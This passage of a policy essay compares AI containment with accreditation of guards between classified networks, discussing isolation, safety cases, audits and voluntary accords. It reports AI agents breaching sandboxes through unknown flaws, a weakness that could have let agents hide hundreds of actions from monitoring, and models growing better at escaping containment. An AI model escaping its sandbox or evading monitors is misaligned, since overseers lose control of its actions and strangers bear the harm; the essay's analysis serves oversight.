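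The objection that isolation makes an AI system less useful is much stronger after release, because an assistant that books travel or repairs a website has to reach the outside world. Intelligence agencies can use a model on an isolated cloud, as Fortune (2024) reported of Microsoft's service, because the documents they want to analyse are already inside, but most customers need a model that can work with things outside.

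Isolation also shifts some of the risk to the people who carry software and results on and off the network. They often use drives, which is how the 2008 worm spread. A programmer who copies code from an isolated model's screen and runs it elsewhere lets the model act outside its boundary, just as the analyst with two workstations carries a secret to a lower level by remembering it. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that models' capabilities have outpaced our ability to detect a loss of control. Strict isolation makes that gap less urgent for the model's direct actions, but detection is almost the only defence against dangerous code and advice that people take off the network.

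The case for isolation is stronger than the case against it during training and tests of dangerous abilities. Models are least predictable then, the outside connection is mostly a convenience, and a company whose model breaks into other people's systems does not bear all of the harm. Fully isolating a released model would amount to withdrawing the product.

### Whether an accreditor could exist

Hugging Face had no say in OpenAI's tests. The Pentagon addresses this problem for cross-domain guards by having both the local official and a department-wide body accept the risk. No such body exists for AI, although several arrangements now fill part of that role.

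On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. In October, the NSA (2026) and other agencies published ten practices for preparing for, detecting and containing incidents during AI training and testing, which are also voluntary.

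OpenAI uses safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead in a given setting. Each one resembles the file an accrediting official reads before signing, except that OpenAI both writes it and decides whether it is good enough. In a pilot earlier in 2026, the outside organisations METR and Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's internal systems and found several weaknesses, one of which could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers said they had not verified the fixes.

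| | Guard between classified networks | Containment of AI at a company, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the requirements | The NSA, now through an interagency committee | The company, with government advice |
| Who tests | A certified laboratory, with simulated attacks that the NSA conducts or supervises | The company, and sometimes invited outsiders |
| Who accepts the risk | A local official and a department-wide body | The company |
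| Who can refuse the connection | Several bodies outside the local organisation | The company |
| When approval runs out | After three years at most | There is no outside approval to run out |

An accreditor would do better to certify the boundary than the model. A sandbox with no outside connections has a policy almost as short as a diode's, and testers can attack it. A model is much harder to judge, and Anthropic admits that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment as severe as its incidents revealed. Qinghua Lu, a member of the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, wants assurance to cover both the AI and the system around it. That is the right aim, and the NSA withdrew the separation kernel profile for the same reason, but only assurance of the surrounding system looks feasible soon.

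Even a certificate for the boundary would soon be out of date, because each new model is better at escaping a sandbox, whereas the skills of the spies a guard faces change slowly. An approval would have to name the most capable model it covers, much as IBM's certificate for PR/SM covers one configuration, and it would lapse when a stronger model arrived.

The environments also change daily, and the approval process for guards could never keep up. Companies can slow down, though. In April, before any of the incidents became public, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. An accreditor could ask for an outer boundary that rarely changes and let researchers alter anything inside it.

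The independence of auditors would be harder to secure. The Ivanti audit showed the risk of letting a product's maker choose the laboratory and help choose the tests, and an external auditor under a voluntary accord could end up in the same position as that laboratory. The government's power as a buyer helps explain why strict rules survived for guards, but it is weak with AI companies because most of their customers are outside government. An accreditor would therefore probably need legal authority to refuse a test.

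Such a body might well have prevented several of the 2026 incidents. A site test should have found the open connection at Anthropic's partner, and perhaps the configuration error in September. The July breach would have been harder to prevent, since OpenAI had tested that sandbox and the agents used flaws that nobody knew about. An accreditor could still have asked why machines supposed to be isolated shared a service with internet access. In the British test, the testers opened the connection on purpose, so an accreditor would have had to decide whether the knowledge was worth the risk to strangers. Those testers came from a government institute set up to judge such risks.
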